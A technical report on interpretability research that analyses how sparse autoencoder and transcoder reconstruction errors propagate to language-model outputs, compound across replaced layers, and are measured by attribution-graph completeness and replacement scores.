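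To test this explanation, Gurnee altered only token 32 of each passage, so its error could not be correlated with errors at other tokens, and measured the KL divergence there and at the next 16 tokens. All the KL divergences fell, but the gap remained. The reconstructions still gave more than twice the KL divergence of the random vectors at the altered token in every layer, and at the token after it in every layer except 11.

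Correlation across tokens is therefore not the whole cause, but it could be part of it. The gap is just over two when one token is altered, and it could be larger when all the tokens are.

### The sensitivity matrix

What remains is the direction of each error. Recall that for small errors the KL divergence is about half the weighted variance of the shift in the logits. A small error $e$ shifts the logits by about $Je$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. Substituting this into the variance gives

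$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,e^{\top}F\,e,\qquad F=J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J$$

where $p$ is the vector of original probabilities and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. Each row of $J$ holds the sensitivity coefficients of one logit, as in the law of propagation of uncertainty, and the sensitivity matrix $F$ combines the rows for all possible next tokens. The formula requires only first derivatives. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains that the term for the network's own curvature drops out because the KL divergence is at its minimum when the error is zero.

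Now average over many errors. Let $S=\mathbb{E}[ee^{\top}]$ be the second-moment matrix, whose entry $S_{ij}$ is the average product of coordinates $i$ and $j$ of the error. If $F$ is the same for every token, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(FS)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}S_{ij}$$

The numerator of FVU is the mean squared length of the error, which equals the trace $\mathrm{tr}(S)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of $S$. It gives every diagonal entry the same weight and leaves out the off-diagonal entries.

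An invented example with two coordinates shows how much this can matter:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries contribute 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 to $\mathrm{tr}(FS)$, and the off-diagonal entries contribute 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.72, for a total of 1.72. The total would be 1.0 if the off-diagonal entries of $S$ were zero, and 0.28 if they were -0.4. The mean squared error is 1.0 in all three cases, but the largest expected KL divergence is about six times the smallest.

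Whether this is an effect of correlation depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that one runs along the sum of the two coordinates and the other along their difference, the sensitivities become 1.9 and 0.1, the error variances become 0.9 and 0.1, and the off-diagonal entries of both matrices become zero. The total is still 1.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.72. The errors are now uncorrelated, and the KL divergence is high because most of the error lies in the sensitive direction. Rotating the axes within one activation vector can't remove correlations between the errors of different tokens or layers.

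The length of an error depends on the coordinates used to describe the activations. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that applying any invertible linear map to a layer's activations and undoing it in later computation leaves every prediction unchanged. Stretching one axis in this way changes the length of an SAE's errors, and therefore its FVU, but not their effect on the output.

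The sensitivity matrix also determines whether the KL divergences from two errors add. For errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ in the same activation, the cross term in the KL divergence is $e_1^{\top}Fe_2$, which can be large even when the errors are perpendicular. With the $F$ above, an error of 0.1 along the first coordinate and an error of 0.1 along the second each give a KL divergence of 0.005. Together they give 0.019 rather than 0.010, even though their squared lengths add exactly. If $F$ were constant, the KL divergences from the linear and nonlinear parts of SAE error would add on average, because least squares leaves every coordinate of one part uncorrelated with every coordinate of the other.

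In a real model, $F$ changes from token to token. If errors tend to be larger on tokens where the output is more sensitive, the average KL divergence is higher than the value calculated from the average $F$ and $S$. But this can't explain Gurnee's gap, because each random vector had the same length as the SAE error on the same token.

### How well the formula works

Picozzi compared the formula's predictions with measured KL divergences for small changes to activations in 11 models of 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

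*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that $F$ is far from uniform. The paper uses $F$ for activation steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. Its method looks for the vector that produces a given change, such as a switch from "run" to "runs", with the least disturbance to other predictions. For the same intended change, a version that treats all directions as equally sensitive typically caused 1.3 times as much unintended KL divergence as the full method on GPT-2 small, 1.8 times as much on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as much on Qwen3-8B.

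SAE errors may be too large for the formula, though. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) extended SAE errors at layer 6 to lengths of up to 101; the average distance between two real activations there is about 82. The KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. The formula predicts growth with the square of the length from the start, so $F$ calculated at zero error is a poor guide to the KL divergence beyond the flat region.

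### Which random errors make a fair comparison

Gurnee's random vectors were isotropic, meaning every direction was equally likely. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which Gurnee listed as a possible explanation for the gap. Gurnee gave the example of a 1,000-dimensional space in which most activations lie in a 500-dimensional subspace and the other dimensions hardly affect the output. Half of an isotropic error's squared length would lie in those other dimensions. If the SAE's error lies entirely in the subspace and the output is equally sensitive to every direction there, the formula gives a gap of exactly two. A gap of 4.5 in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, would require a subspace of about 170 dimensions.

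In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that isotropic vectors are a poor baseline. They drew random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and a step toward one of these changed the output much more than an isotropic step did. A step toward another real activation changed it even more. They did not test SAE errors.

Lee and Heimersheim later found a flaw in those comparisons. A step from the original activation $x$ toward another activation $x'$ follows the direction $x'-x$, so it also removes part of $x$, which an SAE error needn't do. They therefore stepped along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with a matching covariance. These steps had less effect than steps toward another activation, and real and random activations gave similar results. Heimersheim then added a note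 to the earlier report expressing less confidence in its finding about real activations.

The new baselines removed most of Gurnee's gap. Lee and Heimersheim first confirmed that SAE reconstructions change the output much more than isotropic errors of the same length. But at layer 6, SAEs with various numbers of active features had nearly the same average KL divergence as the covariance-matched baseline. At other layers, the SAEs' divergence was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the baseline's, according to the forum version of their paper (2024), which doesn't explain why. Engels and colleagues say that the effect disappears, which is too strong because the comparison varies so much by layer.

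The formula shows why the choice of baseline matters. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ the length of the error. Then, approximately,

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{isotropic}}\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F)}{d},\qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\text{matched}}\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

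A random error with the same pattern of covariance as the activations changes the output more than an isotropic error of the same size if the output is more sensitive to the directions in which activations vary most. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the activations have the same pattern of covariance as the SAE's errors. An isotropic error of the same size then gives a trace of 1.0, while a matched error gives 1.72, the same as the SAE. Using the matched baseline removes the gap but doesn't change the SAE's effect on the output.

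The baseline dispute casts more doubt on the word "pathological" in Gurnee's title than on the measurement. SAE errors do not seem unusually harmful compared with ordinary differences between activations, at least on average at layer 6. But they are more harmful than their length would suggest if all directions mattered equally. Neither baseline lets us convert an FVU of 10% into a share of changed behavior.

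A matching average also doesn't show that the two kinds of error behave alike on individual tokens. Lee and Heimersheim mention their reliance on averages as a limitation, and Gurnee's comparisons on single tokens suggest that averages could hide large differences.

An error with a large effect for its length might be a sign that the SAE has found the right features. Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that models suppress small amounts of noise spread over many features, but not a change concentrated in a few. If so, an SAE that had found the right features but got their strengths slightly wrong would make errors in the directions that affect the output. The experiments on SAE features give this hypothesis only mixed support. Lee and Heimersheim found that steps along SAE features had more effect than isotropic steps, but whether they had more effect than the matched baseline depended on the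 SAE.

Error length can also overstate the effect on the output. End-to-end SAEs, trained to preserve the model's output probabilities, generally have large reconstruction errors but low KL divergence. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened these errors, KL divergence stayed low until the errors reached a length of around 50, then rose sharply. In the forum version, they suggest that these SAEs may achieve low KL divergence by using parts of activation space that real activations rarely occupy.

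### Evidence from newer SAEs

Nobody appears to have repeated Gurnee's comparison on SAEs from 2025 or 2026. In 2024, Logan Riggs described a partial replication in a comment on Gurnee's post, testing attention and MLP outputs in the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. Random changes to GPT-2's first attention output had a very large effect, unlike in Gurnee's results, but Riggs used larger changes and matched the angle between vectors instead of the distance.

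Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied 844 Gemma Scope SAEs and still cite Gurnee's gap as one of the open problems with SAEs. They warn that training an SAE to minimize squared error need not preserve distances measured by $F$. They did not calculate $F$, which would require a Jacobian at every activation.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) provides some indirect evidence by comparing five SAE designs with 64 active features. The last column below, calculated for this report, shows the KL divergence divided by the squared error, scaled so that TopK, a standard design, equals 1. If all the errors were small and had the same mix of directions, every value in the column would be 1.

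| SAE design | Normalized squared error | KL divergence, as reported | KL per unit of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.13 | 109 | 1.0 |
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | 83 | 0.6 |
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 | 2.5 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 651 | 2.2 |
| Gated | 0.36 | 659 | 2.2 |

RouteSAE has about 30% more squared error than TopK but 24% less KL divergence. The comparison is loose, because the designs differ in more than the direction of their errors and some of the errors may be too large for the formula. *ScopeSAE* attributes its high KL divergence to a shift of probability toward the correct next token. This shift may improve the predictions, but it still counts as unexplained behavior because they differ from the original model's.

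The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines how Gemma 2 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs. Replacing residual-stream errors with their averages did far more damage than doing the same to MLP and attention errors. The post did not match the errors by length, so this isn't a test of Gurnee's claim. But inserting the residual-stream errors from a prompt with the other grammatical number pushed the model toward the other verb form, so these errors contain information that affects the choice.

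Gurnee recommended reporting the SAE's KL divergence alongside the KL divergence from random errors of the same size. Benchmarks commonly compare the SAE with ablation instead. Karvonen and colleagues and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) use a KL-based version of loss recovered, equal to one minus the ratio of the SAE's KL divergence to the KL divergence from ablating the activation.

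Ablation usually does so much damage that differences like the one Gurnee found barely change this score. If ablation gives a KL divergence of 10, an SAE with a divergence of 0.4 scores 96%, and a random error as long as the SAE's, with a divergence of 0.1, would score 99%. A fourfold difference in divergence therefore changes the score by only three percentage points.

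## Replacing one layer and replacing all of them

Gurnee altered one layer at a time and left the rest of the network intact. Researchers who want to follow a computation from the prompt to the answer need to replace many layers at once with interpretable substitutes. Each substitute adds its own error, and the later ones work on activations that the earlier ones have changed.

### Building a replacement model

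In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a replacement model for an 18-layer language model that Anthropic uses for research. One layer has no MLP block, so there are 17 blocks to replace. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for this model has 10 million features. The replacement model runs like the original, except that it adds the transcoder's reconstruction to the residual stream in place of each MLP block's output. The attention blocks are unchanged, but they process the altered residual stream.

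Training minimizes the reconstruction error summed over layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

$$L=\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat{y}_\ell-y_\ell\rVert^2+\text{sparsity penalty}$$

Here $y_\ell$ is the output of the MLP block at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is its reconstruction. The loss includes every layer's squared error but no products of different layers' errors. Two transcoders can therefore have the same loss even if one's errors cancel later in the network and the other's reinforce each other.

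A cross-layer transcoder also has a source of shared error, because one feature can contribute to as many as 17 MLP outputs. If the encoder makes the feature 10% too weak, all of those contributions are 10% too weak. These errors add up if the contributions all push the prediction the same way, which seems plausible when a model repeats a computation to strengthen it. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks about Copenhagen, transcoders trained for single layers produced a seven-step chain made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at layer 1. That makes the computation easier to read, but an error in those features reaches many layers.

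### The output error as a sum over layers

Let $e_\ell$ be the transcoder's error at layer $\ell$ when it reads the original model's activations, collected over all the tokens that can affect the prediction. If the errors are small, the error in the output is approximately

$$\delta\approx\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}M_\ell\,e_\ell$$

The matrix $M_\ell$ carries a small change in layer $\ell$'s MLP output forward to the final output, through the residual stream and the later attention blocks and transcoders. It contains the sensitivity coefficients for that layer. If the carried errors average zero, the variance of the output error, summed over its coordinates, is

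$$\mathrm{Var}(\delta)\approx\sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_\ell e_\ell\rVert^2+2\sum_{\ell<m}\mathbb{E}\big[(M_\ell e_\ell)\cdot(M_m e_m)\big]$$

The average reconstruction error per layer leaves out both the matrices and the second sum.

The relevant correlation is between the errors after later layers have carried them to the output. Errors from two layers, like two errors in the same activation, can be perpendicular and still reinforce each other in the output. They can also point in the same direction while the later layers respond to only one of them.

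Suppose that each of 17 layers contributes a carried error with a variance equal to 1% of the variance of the output. If the errors are uncorrelated, the total is 17%. The 17 layers form 136 pairs, and at a pairwise correlation of 0.2 each pair adds 2 × 0.2 × 1% = 0.4%. Together the pairs add 54.4%, which brings the total to about 71%. At a correlation of 0.05 the total is 31%, and at -0.05 it is 3%. A table of the layers' separate contributions would be identical in all four cases. Correlated outputs do not raise the denominator here, as they do with averaged FVUs, because the denominator is always the variance of the final output.

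### Reconstruction and prediction in the 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged across layers, with an average of 88 active features per token. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, had an error of 21.7% with 235 active features.

They then ran the 18-layer replacement model with all 17 substitutes in place and compared its most likely next token with the original's. The test prompts came from a varied public collection. To exclude trivial cases, they kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The two models agreed on 50% of these prompts, so the replacement model got the other half wrong.

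The 11.5% is a share of squared length in the MLP outputs, while the 50% is a share of prompts on which one token outranks all others, so the contrast between them doesn't measure how errors accumulate. How easily an error changes the top token depends on how close the second token is. If the original model gives its top token a probability of 40% and the second 35%, their logits differ by only 0.13. If the probabilities are 75% and 5%, the difference is 2.7. Both prompts would pass the selection. If the error in that difference is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and all other tokens are ignored, the ranking changes 45% of the time in the first case and 0.3% of the time in the second.

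Uncorrelated errors could produce 50% disagreement on prompts where the top two outputs are nearly tied, and strongly correlated errors could produce much less disagreement on easier prompts, so the two percentages can't be converted into a covariance.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how a change spreads through the layers. They used a local replacement model, which is built for a single prompt and adds the transcoder's errors back as constants. It also keeps the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalization, the step that rescales activations between blocks, at their original values. Its output matches the original model's exactly until someone changes an activation. The researchers made the same change in both models at one token, for example by altering a feature, and compared the effects in later layers.

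One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine similarity would have an error of 2 - 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the effects may have differed mostly in direction at that point. Over further layers, their directions drifted apart gradually, while their sizes could diverge drastically. Larger transcoders matched the size of the effects less well, although they reconstruct activations better and match the original model's top token more often.

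These results show that discrepancies compound, but they measure how differently the two models respond to a disturbance. They too leave the covariance of reconstruction errors unmeasured, because the local model has already added those errors back. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the local model doesn't recompute its normalization. The full replacement model does, so the worst of the divergence may not apply to it.

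### Three ways to test the same transcoders

A cleaner comparison uses one scale for single and joint replacement. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made one at the interpretability company Goodfire, using a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They measured the increase in cross-entropy loss under three protocols:

- In single-layer evaluation, a transcoder replaces one MLP block and the other three blocks run normally. The result is an average over the layers.
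- In clean-input evaluation, transcoders replace all four blocks, but each one reads the activations that the original model would have had at that point.
- In error-propagating evaluation, transcoders replace all four blocks and each one reads the activations that the earlier replacements have altered.

Clean-input evaluation requires a parallel run of the original model. In the other two, the altered model can run by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues trained separate sets of transcoders for the different protocols, with 8, 16 or 32 active features. The training loss in every case was the KL divergence at the model's output. The results for per-layer transcoders were:

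| Training | Evaluation | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | One layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 |
| One layer at a time | All four layers together | 0.56–0.99 |
| All layers, clean inputs | All layers, clean inputs | 0.18 at best |
| All layers, clean inputs | All layers, errors propagating | 2.9–3.5 |
| All layers, errors propagating | All layers, errors propagating | 0.32 at best |
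| All layers, errors propagating | All layers, clean inputs | 1.6–2.2 |

Most of the roughly fivefold increase in loss between the first two rows comes from adding the effects of four layers, not from compounding. The four single-layer effects sum to between 0.52 and 0.76. If the ends of the two ranges belong to the same transcoders, the joint result exceeds that sum by 8% to 30%.

For small errors in a well-calibrated model, increases in loss add roughly as KL divergences do. With four equal contributions, an excess of 8% to 30% would then correspond to a pairwise correlation of only 0.03 to 0.10, even if correlation caused the whole excess. Bushnaq and colleagues instead attribute the joint damage to training each transcoder in isolation, which leaves it unable to account for errors that accumulate from other layers.

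The third row shows that joint error can also be much smaller than the sum of the individual errors. Transcoders trained together on clean inputs raised the loss by as little as 0.18 with all four in place, about the same as one separately trained transcoder. One possible reason is that training at the output rewards errors that cancel. A later transcoder doesn't receive the earlier errors in this protocol, but it may be able to predict them because its input activations come from the same text. Another possible reason is that clean inputs prevent an error from passing through the later MLP blocks, where it could grow.

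The apparent cancellation is fragile. When the same transcoders received altered activations, the loss rose by between 2.9 and 3.5. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 2.9 means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 18. Transcoders trained on altered activations failed similarly on clean ones. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate their own MLP blocks. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

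This failure doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs, because the matrices that carry errors to the output also differ between the two evaluations. The transcoders' errors on clean activations are the same in both. In clean-input evaluation, an error travels only through the residual stream and the attention blocks. When errors propagate, it also passes through the later transcoders. Errors that cancel along one set of paths may not cancel along another, even in a perfectly linear network.

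Bushnaq and colleagues' own method divides the model's weight matrices into small parts and trains them to withstand adversarial ablation. It raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols. They attribute this stability partly to training on many patterns of partial ablation and partly to keeping the model's original architecture. In clean-input evaluation, however, the method raised the loss by 0.42, compared with 0.23 for per-layer transcoders with 16 active features.

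Stability across protocols would also be somewhat surprising for a faithful but imperfect approximation. If its errors at different layers were independent, replacing four layers should degrade performance about four times as much as replacing one. Equal degradation would require an average correlation of about -0.25 under the equal-variance formula, close to the lower limit of -1/3 for four components. The errors may cancel to that extent, or the small-error approximation may fail, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

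### Full replacement in image models

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, provide single and joint figures for an image classifier. They used CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer transformer that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional class token collects information from the patches, and the model classifies the image by comparing that token's final vector with vectors for the names of the classes. They trained the transcoders on the original model's activations, then let errors propagate when testing them. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly in three data sets:

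| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 43.12 | 80.42 |
| Last layer | 61.31 | 43.26 | 80.54 |
| Last 2 | 61.20 | 43.10 | 80.58 |
| Last 5 | 62.08 | 43.10 | 80.44 |
| Last 9 | 54.84 | 41.34 | 75.36 |
| All 12 | 51.12 | 39.12 | 68.90 |

On CIFAR-100, replacing the last layer lowers accuracy by 0.34 percentage points, and replacing all twelve lowers it by 10.5, more than double the 4.1 points expected from multiplying the single-layer loss by twelve. However, the last layer is not representative of the other layers. Its transcoder explains at least 96% of the variance in its MLP outputs, compared with about 86% around layers 7 to 9 (counting from zero). Also, no attention block follows it, so errors in the patch tokens can't reach the class token, and their sensitivity coefficients are zero. Consistent with this, accuracy after replacing the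 last layer was identical whether Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the outputs for all tokens or only for the class token.

Nearly all of the damage seems to come from patch tokens in earlier layers. Replacing only the class token's MLP outputs in all twelve layers gave an accuracy of 61.74% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the original. Replacing only the patch tokens' outputs gave 51.12%, the same as replacing the outputs for all tokens. The size of the reconstruction error again predicts the effect poorly. The layers with the worst reconstruction are among the last five, which the transcoders can replace without losing accuracy.

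Calculating the sum of independent effects would require testing each of the twelve layers separately, ideally with KL divergence. Accuracy is less sensitive because it changes only when an error changes an image's predicted class. On COCO and ImageNet-100, replacing the last layer slightly improved accuracy, so multiplying that result by twelve would predict that replacing all the layers improves accuracy.

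In image generators, errors can also accumulate across steps. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained 32 transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that turns random noise into an image in four steps. The model has separate MLP blocks for image tokens and text tokens, and the transcoders cover both kinds in 16 layers. Each step begins with the result of the previous one, so an error in the first step passes through the whole network three more times.

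The separate transcoders had normalized errors of 0.04 to 0.30 for image tokens and 0.001 to 0.011 for text tokens. With all 32 in place, the final latents (the numbers that the model decodes into an image) had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals and a mean squared error of 0.48, over 512 prompts. If the two sets of latents have equal lengths, a similarity of 0.78 means the squared error is about 43% of the original's squared length. The images kept their composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Mazur and colleagues don't report the effect of a single transcoder on the final latents, so nobody can calculate an excess from these results.

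Another of their tests shows how much later steps can magnify an error. They built a local replacement model that should reproduce the original exactly, apart from rounding errors, and used it for one of the four steps. The rounding errors produced a mean squared error in the latents of 0.00008 when it was used at the last step and 0.025 when it was used at the first, about 300 times as much. The rounding errors may have differed in size between the two steps, but most of the difference probably comes from the three further passes through the network. A single early error can grow this much without any correlation between layers, and the matrices $M_\ell$ already account for such growth if it is proportional to the error.

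### Telling the causes apart

Joint error counts as excessive when it is larger than the sum of the effects of replacing each layer separately. The excess has at least three possible causes.

**Correlated errors.** The errors on clean activations push the output in the same direction, so the cross terms are positive.

**Nonlinear compounding.** The effect of two errors together differs from the sum of their separate effects, even if neither error changes. For example, an attention block multiplies a weight by a value. If the correct weight is 0.5 and the correct value is 10, their product is 5. Raising the weight to 0.6 adds 1, and so does raising the value to 12, but doing both adds 2.2 rather than 2.

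When every layer is replaced, a transcoder trained on the original model's activations receives altered ones, and its error is larger than it was on the originals. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their replacement model runs on such altered inputs.

A researcher can separate the causes by measuring four quantities on the same text. Each measures the size of a shift in the logits by its weighted variance, which is about twice the KL divergence when the shift is small. The values in the last column are invented.

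| Quantity | How to measure it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate effects | Replace one layer at a time and add the variances of the shifts | 0.10 |
| Effect predicted by a linear model | Add the same shifts token by token, then take the variance | 0.25 |
| Joint effect of the clean errors | Keep the original MLP blocks, but subtract every layer's clean error from its output in a single run | 0.30 |
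| Full replacement | Run all the transcoders with errors propagating | 0.50 |

In this example, correlated errors account for the increase from 0.10 to 0.25, and nonlinear compounding for the increase from 0.25 to 0.30. The rest arises because the transcoders make different errors on altered inputs than on clean ones. Any of these differences could be negative. For the 18-layer model, the experiment would take 20 runs per passage: 17 with one layer replaced, one with the original model, and two for the last two rows.

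In the third run, the original blocks respond to the altered activations as they normally would, whereas in clean-input evaluation the later MLP outputs stay fixed whatever happens earlier. The difference between clean-input and error-propagating evaluation therefore includes both the network's normal response to an error and the additional errors the transcoders make.

A second way to check for correlation is to repeat the joint run with random signs. For each passage, the researcher multiplies each layer's error by +1 or -1 at random, using the same sign for all tokens. This leaves the size of every error unchanged, and the cross terms between layers average to zero over many draws. In a linear network, the average variance of the shift then equals the sum of the separate effects. If the real signs give a much larger shift than random ones, the layers' errors reinforce each other.

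Explaining the difference between the last two rows of the table requires one more experiment, because a transcoder's error can change on altered inputs even when those inputs aren't especially unusual. The researcher could train new transcoders on activations from the replacement model, using the original MLP block's response to those activations as the target. A loss at the model's output would be unsuitable because it would let the transcoders learn to compensate for each other again. If the difference shrinks after retraining, unfamiliar inputs were probably the cause.

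## The share of an attribution graph that comes from errors

To study how a model handled a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use the local replacement model, which adds each transcoder's error back as a constant. They use it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which parts of the model contributed to the prediction and by how much. The graph includes the errors, so one can measure how much of the prediction comes from them. The standard scores measure this with absolute values, so they don't show which contributions reinforce each other and which cancel.

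### Building the graph

An attribution graph has four kinds of node. Embedding nodes represent the tokens of the prompt, feature nodes represent the active transcoder features, and output nodes represent the most likely next tokens. An error node represents what the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and token. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version of the method that includes ten output tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability.

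An edge is a signed number, the direct contribution of one node to another. If a source $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight that connects it to a target $t$, the edge is their product, and the target's total input is the sum of its edges:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

For embedding and error nodes, $a_s$ is 1. The weight adds up every route from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the attention blocks without passing through another feature. An edge raises the target's input if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative. The sum is exact because the local replacement model keeps the attention patterns and normalization divisors fixed, so every step between one feature and the next is linear.

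Ameisen and colleagues prompted their 18-layer model with the name of an invented organization, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an open parenthesis and an N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". One of the features that promote "DAG" has 41 listed inputs, scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1. The largest positive input, +0.068, comes from a "say D_" feature, where the underscore stands for any letter. The largest in absolute value, -0.153, comes from a feature for an "n" at the start of a word.

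*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the graph reproduces the original model exactly, though only on the given input. The match is exact because the error nodes supply whatever the reconstructions lack.

An exact match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is good. If a transcoder always returned zero, the local replacement model would still be exact, because the error nodes would hold the entire output of every MLP block. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a similar problem with SAEs. Without error nodes, all the information that passes through an SAE has to be in its features, so better SAEs give more faithful circuits. Adding error nodes lets information bypass the features, so one has to measure how much of it does.

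### From signed edges to influence

Ameisen and colleagues first calculate each node's influence on the output:

1. Replace every edge with its absolute value. (They mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but their published pseudocode takes absolute values.)
2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, where $A_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$.
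3. Define the strength of a path as the product of its edges in $A$, and add up the strengths of all the paths between each pair of nodes:

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

The term $A^2$ covers paths of two edges, $A^3$ paths of three, and so on. The series ends because the graph has no loops. A node's influence is its entry in the output node's row of $B$. If there are several output nodes, its influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

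Suppose a graph has one output, one feature, one embedding and two error nodes. The output receives +6 from the feature, +2 from the embedding and -2 from a late error. The feature receives +3 from the embedding and +1 from an early error. Taking absolute values and scaling each node's inputs to sum to 1 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the output, and 0.75 and 0.25 for the feature. The embedding reaches the output directly and through the feature, so its influence is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65. The late error's influence is 0.2. The early error reaches the output only through the feature, so its influence is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

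### The completeness and replacement scores

The replacement score is the fraction of end-to-end paths, weighted by strength, that start at embedding nodes rather than error nodes. In the example it is 0.65. The completeness score is the fraction of input edges that come from features or embeddings rather than errors, with each edge weighted by the influence of the node it enters. In symbols,

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

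where $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of its input that comes from errors, and the sums run over nodes that have inputs. An output node's influence counts as its probability, or 1 if it is the only output. In the example the output has an error share of 0.2 and the feature has one of 0.25, so completeness is (0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75) / 1.6, or 0.78.

Ameisen and colleagues say that completeness gives more partial credit than the replacement score. If an error node feeds a feature, completeness still counts that feature as an explained input to the next node, whereas the replacement score counts the path as unexplained.

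The two scores have a simple relationship. Start at the output and step backward at random, choosing each edge with a probability equal to its share in $A$, until you reach a node without inputs. The chance of ending at an error is one minus the replacement score. The chance of stepping onto an error, averaged over all steps, is one minus completeness. Therefore

$$1-\text{replacement}=L\,(1-\text{completeness})$$

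where $L$ is the average number of steps. The invented graph has an $L$ of 1.6, and 1.6 × 0.22 is 0.35. At a given completeness, longer paths mean a lower replacement score.

Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for one example prompt, apparently "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone":

| Transcoder with 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
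|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The four figures in the table come from this prompt alone. The paper also plots averages over a larger set of prompts, and these show the same advantage for cross-layer transcoders.

Errors make up almost the same share of each step in both rows. If each pair of scores comes from a single graph, the relationship above implies average path lengths of about 2.0 for the cross-layer transcoder and 2.9 for the per-layer one. With paths as short as the cross-layer transcoder's, the per-layer transcoder would have a replacement score of 0.57, so most of the gap in that score comes from path length. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also measured shorter average paths from embeddings to outputs for the cross-layer transcoder (2.3) than for the per-layer one (3.7).

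*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Those figures imply paths of about four edges, twice as long as in the table, so differences in the models or in the calculation may account for some of the gap. The same names can also refer to different quantities. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the versions of these scores on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, credit only the features that a user has sorted into groups.

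### What absolute values hide

Suppose a node receives +10 and -9 from two features and +0.5 from each of two errors. The absolute values sum to 20, and the errors account for 1 of that, or 5%. But the features' contributions nearly cancel, so the net input is 2, and half of it comes from the errors. If the node needs an input of 1.5 to become active, it would be inactive without the errors, because its input would be only 1.

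The score can also overstate the effect of errors. If a feature contributes +10 to a node's input and two errors contribute +5 and -5, the errors' share is 50% by absolute value, although removing both errors would leave the input unchanged.

The table below includes both examples and the real "DAG" feature, whose listed inputs include six errors: +0.040, +0.036, +0.014, +0.008, -0.006 and -0.007.

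| Inputs | Errors' share by absolute values | With negative edges set to zero | Errors' share of net input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features +10 and -9, errors +0.5 and +0.5 | 5% | 9% | 50% |
| Feature +10, errors +5 and -5 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
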